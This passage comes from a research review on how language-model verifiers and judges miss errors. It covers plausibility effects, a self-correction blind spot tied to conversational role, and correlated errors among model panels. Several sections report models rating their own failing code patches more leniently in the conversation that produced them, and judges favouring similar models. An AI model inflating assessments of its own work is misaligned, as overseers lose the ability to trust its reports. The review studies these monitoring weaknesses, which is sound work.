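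Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier's error detection, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger, but they don't name the models. In Zhou and colleagues' paper, these numbers describe a single verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, judging maths answers from two generators. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%.

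These numbers are an illustration, not an average. Of the two generators, only Qwen3-32B comes from the verifier's model family, so errors that Qwen models share, rather than the generator's strength, could explain part of the fall. The general trend is better evidence for this view because it also appears with verifiers from other families.

### Wrong answers that the model did not write

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to judge its own answers to 1,929 trivia questions, along with wrong answers, called foils, that GPT-4o had written for the same questions. Hard foils were plausible and close to the right answer, easy foils were on topic but clearly wrong, and unrelated foils came from a different subject. The prompt called each one "the candidate's answer", so it didn't indicate that Gemma had written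 some of them.

The researchers used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a score from psychology, to measure how well Gemma told right answers from wrong ones. It compares how often someone accepts right answers with how often they accept wrong ones, and expresses the difference in standard deviations. A score of zero means the person or model can't tell the two apart. After each verdict, Gemma could also give a new answer.

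| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Accepted as correct | d′ | Gemma then gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 | 49% (from the main experiment) |
| Hard foil | 31% | 2.57 | 75% |
| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 | 93% |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | 99% |

The clearest evidence for the claim about plausibility comes from comparing the three kinds of foil. GPT-4o wrote all three kinds for the same questions, but Gemma accepted 31% of the most plausible foils and 2% of the least plausible.

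The 28-percentage-point gap between Gemma's own errors and the hard foils is harder to interpret because the two sets cover different questions. Gemma's own errors all come from questions it failed, while the foils cover every question, including the many it could answer. In the main experiment, which used a larger set of 7,227 trivia questions, Gemma got 75.5% right. If it did about as well here and accepted 59% of hard foils on the questions it failed, the same rate as for its own errors, it would need to accept only 22% of hard foils on the other questions to produce the overall hard-foil rate of 31%. The published figures are therefore compatible with no own-error excess. Testing for one would require comparing Gemma's own errors only with the foils for questions it failed.

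The paper gives two explanations for the result. One passage explains Gemma's readiness to say yes by how hard the answer is to evaluate, while the caption to a chart of the same results describes it as specific to answers the model generated. The experiment can't show which is right, because Gemma's own errors differ from the foils in both respects.

The last column of the table shows how often Gemma changed the answer, whether or not the new answer was right. When it replaced a foil, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time. When it replaced one of its own wrong answers in the main experiment, the new answer was right only about a third of the time. Kumaran and colleagues point out that Gemma had answered most of the foil questions correctly on its first attempt. It could therefore repeat its earlier answer to those questions, but it had no earlier right answer to return to when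 correcting its own errors.

Kumaran and colleagues also looked at Gemma's internal activity just after it had read an answer. Using this activity, a simple classifier could predict which of its own errors Gemma would catch, with an AUROC of 0.958. A second classifier predicted how many of 20 fresh attempts at a question would succeed, a measure of the question's difficulty. If the first classifier were only detecting difficulty, the two should rely on much the same activity, but they relied on almost entirely different patterns. The first pattern could still be linked to difficulty, since two separate patterns can rise and fall together from question to question. But the finding agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results, where the particular wrong answer mattered more than the question.

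### Three models check one another's proofs

Neither study compared how well strong models catch their own errors and one another's. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the leading models at the time. The three models wrote solutions, mostly proofs, to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers kept 200 of the solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in them, of which 780 were wrong. Each model then judged the steps in its own solutions and in those of the other two.

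Overall, GPT-5 caught 78.7% of the wrong steps, Gemini 78.6% and Claude 43.7%. Weaker models caught far fewer because they accepted almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, accepted 98.4% of the correct steps but caught only 10.1% of the wrong ones.

Claude was the weakest of the three at writing proofs, with 4 completely correct solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest for all three verifiers to catch, as the view predicts. But Gemini caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, which fits the view badly because authorship should not matter if the view is right.

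GPT-5's results weaken this objection. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, not in its own, so Gemini's errors seem to be hard for other verifiers to catch too. But GPT-5 was the better solver, with clearly more solutions that were correct from start to finish, so if stronger generators make more convincing errors, its errors should have been the hardest to catch. Generator strength could explain why Claude's errors were easier to catch than the other two models', but not why Gemini's were harder to catch than GPT-5's.

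Gemini would show an own-error excess only if its error detection fell further on its own solutions than GPT-5's did on the same solutions. Pandit and colleagues give these rates only in a chart. A small difference wouldn't mean much anyway, because the rates come from just 200 solutions and the wrong steps within a solution are not separate errors. The mathematicians marked every step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a verifier that overlooks one mistake may be counted as missing several.

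The results for correct steps also fit this view poorly. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Plausible mistakes can't explain this difference, because these steps contain no mistakes. Gemini may more readily accept its own steps, whether or not they are correct, or GPT-5's proofs may be harder for another model to follow.

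## The view that the answer's place in the conversation hides the error

On this view, a model often has what it needs to recognise its mistake but doesn't act on it because the mistake is in its own turn. If so, moving the same words to the user's turn should be enough for the model to catch many more errors, without a second model to check them. The previous two views don't predict this, because the move doesn't change what the model knows or how plausible the answer looks.

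A researcher can easily test this idea by writing a wrong answer into the model's turn and letting the model continue as if it had written the answer itself.

### The same error in two places

Tsui does this in Self-Correction Bench with three sets of errors. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school maths problems, each with a worked solution in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder maths problems with real mistakes made by a language model that was not among those tested.

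Each error appears once in the model's turn and once in the user's, with the same question and the same surrounding text. Tsui counts how often the model goes on to reach the right final answer, and calculates what he calls the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On the grade-school problems, for example, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own turn. The blind spot is one minus the ratio of the second rate to the first, which here is 97.1%. It would be zero if the error's place made no difference.

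Because the measure is a ratio, the blind spot can be large even when the difference in accuracy is modest. On the harder problems, the same model scored 18.1% when the errors were in the user's turn and 2.0% when they were in its own. That is a blind spot of 89%, but moving the errors to the user's turn produced only about 16 more correct answers in 100.

Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first, and their average blind spot was 64.5%. This means that, on average, their success at correcting an error fell by nearly two thirds when the error moved into their own turn, not that they missed 64.5% of the errors. The models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%.

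The effect also appears in a closed model and outside maths. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4% on the same three sets, and four open models averaged 62.8% on puzzles about logic and keeping track of objects.

One weakness of the comparison is that it changes the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to begin a reply, and the obvious reply is a comment on the answer. When "The answer is 3" is in the model's own turn, the reply is already complete and the model can stop. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate whose turn the error is in from where it comes in the conversation, and he limits his claims to conversational role rather than authorship.

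### Why "Wait" helps

Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the wrong answer in the model's turn, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows the share of cases in which the 14 models reached the right answer.

| Where the error stood | Trivial questions | Grade-school maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
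| The user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. The word may work partly as a hint that something is wrong. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't show how often it would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Tsui blames the training data. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on example conversations, and people prefer examples in which the assistant gets things right the first time. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five ordinary training sets, the median example contained none. In two sets of reasoning traces, the long working that reasoning models write before they answer, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the contrast,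 because the traces are much longer than ordinary answers and words like "However" have other uses. But a model trained on the ordinary sets would still get few examples of an assistant correcting itself partway through a reply.

Reasoning models fit this account, since Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot. He also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of those traces were about subjects other than maths, so Llama hadn't just become better at maths. (The traces came from other models, so this is not a test of training a model on its own errors.)

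Part of that fall comes from how the blind spot is calculated. On the grade-school problems, fine-tuning also lowered Llama's accuracy when the errors were in the user's turn, from 65.2% to 55.6%, and that drop would shrink the measured blind spot even if self-correction didn't improve. Most of the improvement is real, though, because Llama's accuracy when the errors were in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

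Fine-tuning can reduce the effect, but that doesn't prove that a lack of corrections in the training data caused it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) instead attributes the effect to how errors spread through a model's attention mechanism, which lets each word draw on earlier ones.

Tsui also recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of each error, and calculated the average difference between errors in the model's own turn and the same errors in the user's turn. Subtracting this difference while the model processed errors in its own turn raised accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, whereas random changes of the same size never raised it above 2.8%. So what the model encodes about whose turn it is affects whether it corrects the error. Other factors must also matter, because 31.4% is still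 less than half of what the model achieved with errors in the user's turn. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the activity along the direction of this difference, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

### Pointing out an error and getting the answer right

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem that a model can simply stop. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own working and then told the model to audit its reasoning. In the comparison conditions, they gave the same instruction but also repeated the claim in a user message, as a tool's output or in a block marked as memory.

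In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The best placement raised the rejection rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 tasks. Chen and colleagues had also selected tasks on which the model failed to correct the claim without the audit instruction, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

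Repeating a claim also draws attention to it. To check whether this explained the gain, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own working. For Qwen2.5-72B, this raised the rate by only 6.7 points, while the memory block raised it by 53.3 points, from 16.7% to 70%. Setting the claim apart did account for some of the gain, because putting it in plain brackets with no role attached raised the rate to 33.3%.

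However, the models' final answers hardly improved. The models often recalculated the right value and carried on without mentioning the false one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but didn't treat it as something they could reject. Leaving the error unmentioned may not matter much to a user who only wants the final answer, but it matters a great deal if the task is to report whether the working contains a mistake.

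Another of their tests suggests a larger effect on final answers. On maths tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, a false claim ended up in the model's final answer 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own working, and at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside source. The two results come from differently selected tasks, so it isn't clear how much the role effect changes answers in general.

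### Errors that the models really made

The tests above used errors from other sources, but Tsui also tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on their own errors. Tsui took these errors from two existing collections and put them in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the collection.

The blind-spot formula is not useful here because Tsui could include only errors that the models had left uncorrected, so accuracy in the model's own turn is zero by definition. The formula would give 100% even if the models corrected just one in a thousand of these errors after the move.

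The remaining 90% or so may reflect missing knowledge. A model that got a problem wrong may not know how to solve it, and moving its answer to another turn doesn't change that. Inserted errors can't measure this part because the formula divides by the model's success at correcting errors in the user's turn, which is meant to exclude errors that the model can't correct anywhere. Inserted errors also tend to fall on problems that the model could have solved, as did the foils that GPT-4o wrote for Gemma.

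The contrast is large. The 14 models corrected about 88% of inserted errors on grade-school maths when the errors were in the user's turn. Harder problems explain some of the difference. When Tsui removed the two olympiad-level sources from one of the collections, the three models' scores on it rose from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%, which is still low.

Tsui treats the range of 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The true share could be higher, because a model that rejected the wrong answer but failed to find the right one would count as a failure. But the range could overestimate the role effect, because a model that retries questions it got wrong will get some right wherever the old answer appears in the conversation. Jin and colleagues' models, for example, corrected 8.3% of their errors by answering again. Isolating the role effect on natural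 errors would also require giving the model a second attempt with the error still in its own turn.

### Rating code in the conversation that produced it

Khullar and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by asking models for a rating instead of a correction. In their code-correctness experiment, models wrote patches for reported problems in real software projects, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct on a ten-point scale. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests.

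When the patch appeared in the user's turn of a fresh context, the ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a passing patch was rated above a failing one about 99% of the time. The AUROC dropped to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn, and to 0.92 when it gave the rating in its next turn. Ratings rose most for failing patches when the patch appeared in the model's own turn. If all the ratings had risen equally, the AUROC would not have changed.

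The bias was also stronger when the model had written the patch itself. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch into the rater's own turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across many pairs of models, scores rose mainly when the rater and the writer were the same model. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 is just easier to sway, which could otherwise explain the example they plot, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rate GPT-5's patches. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models don't mean that such models are immune.

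If only the turn mattered, foreign patches would have gained as much as the model's own. A reader commenting on *Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, an online post about the study, asked whether the effect might come from the same text appearing twice in the context. Repetition alone would help foreign patches too, so it can't explain the difference. The researchers told another reader that models showed little extra leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context. Moving the check to a fresh context therefore seems to remove most of the bias for these patches.

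That result is much more encouraging than Tsui's figures for natural errors, but the two studies set different tasks. Khullar and colleagues only needed a model to score failing patches below passing ones, while Tsui needed it to find the right answer. Tsui's models were also far smaller. An AUROC of 0.99 also doesn't give the false acceptance rate, because a verifier can rank patches almost perfectly and still accept many bad ones if its passing score is too low.

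### When the prompt names the author

Chae and colleagues found a clear effect of labels for story ingredients, and Khullar and colleagues found a weak one, but the two effects are similar in size. Khullar and colleagues had models rate insecure patches for risk rather than correctness, and average scores under different statements of authorship typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues' labels made an average difference of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Both are around 5% to 7% of the scale. Khullar and colleagues' effect seemed weak because they compared it with the much larger effect of the conversation turn, while Chae and colleagues had 4,800 ratings, enough to establish that a small shift was real.

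Labels don't always make a judge more favourable, either. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "self" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. They note that they haven't tested tasks with a checkable answer, where a label could affect false acceptance.

The label also has a different kind of effect from the turn, because a false label worked as well as a true one, while the turn mattered much less when another model had written the patch.

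In one experiment, stated authorship did make a difference on questions with right answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer, sometimes with advice from a supposed second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice in its own turn, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had blanked it out. When they attributed the first answer to another model, showing or hiding it made almost no difference (33.2% against 31.3%).

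This measures how firmly a model sticks to an answer, right or wrong, so it isn't a false acceptance rate. The same paper shows a limit to the effect. On a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one and left it in the model's turn. The model changed it 74.5% of the time. A model can therefore correct an obvious error in its own turn, at least when the next message invites a change.

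### What a fresh context can repair

Checking an answer in a fresh context moves the answer to the user's turn and removes the conversation that led to it. This should help whenever the model knows enough to recognise the error. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found that a second review worked better in a new session than in the old one. A fresh context can't help with errors that the model doesn't know enough to recognise, and Tsui's results suggest that a small model makes many of these.

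Models sometimes miss their own errors more than other models' errors even in a fresh context. Jin and colleagues' verifiers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' when every answer was in the user's turn, so the answer's place in the conversation can't have caused this difference.

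## The view that different models share too many errors for a second one to help much

On this view, models from different companies share many errors because companies train them on much of the same text. If one model wrongly gives "aluminium" as the lightest structural metal, another company's model may miss the error because it learned the same mistake from the same blogs. Switching to a different verifier would then catch few extra errors, and a developer would gain more by making the verifier more accurate.

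In the notation of the re-solving view, r and s are both high. A model often repeats its own errors, but other models often make them too, so the own-error excess is small. Models could fail on the same questions because some questions are harder, as in Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model, or because their training data or methods are similar.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

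*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. Stanford University's HELM supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

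When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Nearly every pair matched more often than random choice would predict.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are much more plausible than others, and two models with nothing else in common could both choose the most plausible one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

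The researchers also looked at which features of a pair went with higher agreement. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher on Hugging Face when both models came from the same company, but only 2.2 points higher on HELM. Sharing a base architecture went with a further 7.6 points on Hugging Face; HELM had no architecture data. After adjusting for these features, predicted agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on HELM when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So on HELM, choosing a verifier from another company would remove little of the agreement, and choosing a more accurate one could increase it.

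Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Models also agree on wrong answers when the questions aren't multiple choice. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five models on MATH, a set of maths problems where two models are unlikely to write the same wrong answer by chance. On 53% of the questions that several models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer.

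The same researchers gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet the correlation between two models' choices was as high as 0.35 for some pairs. Some agreement on multiple-choice tests may therefore come from shared response habits, such as a tendency to pick a certain letter, rather than from shared false beliefs.

To see how shared errors affect judging, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. It overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. The judge only re-solved the questions, so the test doesn't measure the effect of showing it a plausible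 answer.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Accurate models often agree just because they are both right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. One older measure, error consistency, takes the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and measures how far it exceeds the share expected if their errors were independent. The expected share is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) for two models that are each 90% accurate, and 50% for two that are each 50% accurate. But error consistency counts two wrong models as agreeing even when they give different wrong answers.

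Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that separates different wrong answers. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the results. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose according to its probabilities, and the average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement comes from two imaginary independent models that are as good as the real ones at finding the right option and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong ones. Then:

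CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the right option an average probability of 70%. Their expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12 ÷ 0.48, or 0.25. A score of zero means they agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This would follow if training leaves mainly shared errors, as Knight and Leveson suggested of software testing. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubted that difficulty explains the trend. However, when their similarity measure, CAPA, estimates how often models would agree by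 chance, it assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

The researchers then had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. Across all nine judges, models with higher CAPA similarity to the judge tended to receive higher scores. This correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy.

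This result partly counts against the view. It suggests that a judge from another company can be lenient if it makes similar mistakes, but that a sufficiently different judge would be less lenient. The scores combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how much lower that judge's false acceptance rate would be.

### Shared habits or shared difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with larger sets of models. (Nikhil Garg is also an author of Kim and colleagues' paper.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, then predicts the chance of a correct response. Any correlation between two models that remains after accounting for these predictions is more than ability and difficulty can explain. They fitted a separate difficulty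 to each answer option, so their method also accounts for how tempting each wrong option is.

Once the analysis included question difficulty, the remaining correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. This does not necessarily mean that the models shared few errors beyond those that hard questions and tempting options produce.

A second experiment shows why that conclusion is premature. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations among them almost vanished, although these models probably share much of their training. The correlations reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models. The method has to infer each question's difficulty from the models' mistakes, so if every model in the sample has learned the same falsehood, questions that depend on it simply look hard. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of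 difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

The paper left the question open for HELM. Among the Hugging Face models, which are more varied, it found clusters that seemed to follow developers and model families rather than skill in particular subjects, so it concluded that some of the error sharing was real.

A developer choosing between existing verifiers has the same problem whatever causes the models to share errors. The cause matters more for whether a better verifier could exist. A model with different training might avoid errors that come from shared training data, but it would have no such advantage on questions that are hard for every model of its ability.

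### How much a less similar model gains

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) worked out how accuracy and correlation combine. For two models judging the same false claims, they defined false agreement as the share of those claims that both accept.

Let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement. By definition, the covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

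false agreement = p₁p₂ + covariance

The covariance also equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). This gives

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose the first model has an error rate of 10%. The table compares three possible second models, using the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families (0.36) and across them (0.26).

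| Second model | Its error rate | ρ | Overlap if independent | Extra from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 0.50% | 2.35% | 2.9% |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 0.50% | 1.70% | 2.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 3% | 0.36 | 0.30% | 1.84% | 2.1% |

Choosing a second model from a different family helps about as much here as cutting the second model's error rate from 5% to 3%. That is a sizeable gain, so the formula alone doesn't show that improving accuracy is better than changing family. Even a second model from the same family rejects about 71% of the false claims that the first model accepts, so it would still be useful.

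Whether accuracy or diversity matters more depends on how accurate the models already are. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, error rates were often around 20%, and about half of false agreement would have occurred even if the models' errors were independent. Choosing a less correlated model can't reduce that half. If both models have error rates of 1%, nearly all false agreement comes from correlation. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut false agreement by 27%. To get the same reduction without lowering ρ, the second model would have to nearly halve its error rate. The argument for accuracy over diversity is therefore stronger for weak verifiers than for strong ones, if changing model family lowers the correlation equally for both.

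Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets. Their comparison of families used classifiers on the models' internal activity, known as probes, rather than the verdicts that the models wrote. They used two types:

| Type of probe | ρ within families | ρ across families | False agreement within families | False agreement across families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
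| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Correlation was lower across families than within them with both mass-mean and logistic probes. False agreement was also lower across families with mass-mean probes, but it was higher with logistic ones. The comparison was slightly unfair to cross-family pairs because two families contained only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement was still lower across families with mass-mean probes (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within families), but it was 8.4% for both kinds of pair with logistic probes. With the models also matched by size, neither type of probe showed a reliable difference.

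Accuracy had a clearer effect. With both methods set to accept claims equally often, replacing the models' own yes-or-no verdicts with mass-mean probes lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the drop came from fewer errors, since the overlap expected if errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra overlap from correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

However, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so which models are paired can matter much more than whether they come from different families. On average, two probes disagreed on about two-fifths of the more accurate one's mistakes. A second model can therefore catch a useful share of errors, even if choosing one from another family adds little.

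Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims rather than each other's answers. They warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges the other's answers. A generator's wrong answers are a selected set and may be more convincing than false claims from a dataset.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment somewhat closer to that situation. Some models selected quotations for or against a claim, an auditor model judged what each quotation established, and a program determined the verdict or abstained. Over 300 claims, 77% to 81% of the verdicts were correct, depending on the auditor. Using a larger auditor, or one from another family, did not make the verdicts more reliable or their errors more independent of those made by a single model that read the same evidence. However, the auditor judged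 selected quotations rather than another model's finished answer.

### What correlation does to a panel

Some developers use several models as judges and take a majority vote. If the judges' errors are correlated, each new judge adds less information than the one before. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent judges. The average of k independent judges' errors has a variance of σ²/k, where σ² is the variance for one judge. If each pair of judges has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (k−1)ρ)/k. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is

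effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used five open models, each with two different prompts, as ten judges choosing the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which by the formula made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

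In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Some of these shared errors may occur because models interpret the task differently from people. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people were divided. On items that every judge got wrong, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. If the models all use a broader definition of contradiction than most people do, they will look as if they share a blind spot. Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 6.8% of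 the panel's shortfall in the main test, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may differ from what is hard for models.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Their average errors on each question had a mean correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not clearly more correlated within a model family than across families. Averaging repeated estimates could cancel random variation, but not an error that most of the models made in the same direction.

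Combining judges may help less when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The models' accuracy averaged 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the small open models' mistakes, hardly changed the correlation on these pairs.

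The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. By the false-agreement formula, two judges with 8% error rates and a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items. Replacing one with a judge that is wrong 34% of the time, roughly the average for the small models, would lower this to 3.6% at a correlation of 0.07. The weaker judge would therefore expose more of the stronger judge's errors, but it would also raise about ten times as many false alarms. It would be wrong while the stronger judge was right on 30% of all items, compared with 3% for the judge it replaced.

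For the same reason, the effective number can't be used to predict how accurate a vote will be. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and voted correctly 91.5% of the time. The three leading judges were equivalent to only 1.4 but voted correctly 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, where the leading judges were less accurate, the mixed panel voted correctly more often than they did, 71.3% of the time against 68.0%.

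The exact correlation between every pair of models' errors doesn't determine how a panel will perform. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one panel, each model is the only one to miss one of the first three questions, and all three miss the fourth. In another, all three models get the first question right, and a different pair misses each of the other three. In both panels, every model gets half the questions wrong, every pair shares exactly one error, and every correlation is zero. Yet a majority vote gets three questions right in the first panel and only one in the second.

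Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those questions. Across 67 models from 21 providers, all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. That 5.2% is just 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain. At least one model was right on the other 94.8%, but a developer would need some way to tell which one.

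### Why measures of shared error disagree

Kim and colleagues' 60% and the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found between two models' self-consistent errors could both be true of the same two models, though they seem to conflict. Suppose models A and B each get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. They both fail on 150, and on 90 of these they give the same wrong answer. On 60 questions, A gives the same wrong answer every time researchers sample it, and B reliably gives that answer too on six of them.

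| What the researcher measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often the answers match when both models are wrong, as Kim and colleagues did | 90 ÷ 150 | 60% |
| How strongly being wrong is correlated, as Kohli did | (0.15 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21 | 0.29 |
| The share of A's errors that B also makes (s) | 90 ÷ 300 | 30% |
| The share of A's self-consistent errors that B makes every time, as Tan and colleagues did | 6 ÷ 60 | 10% |

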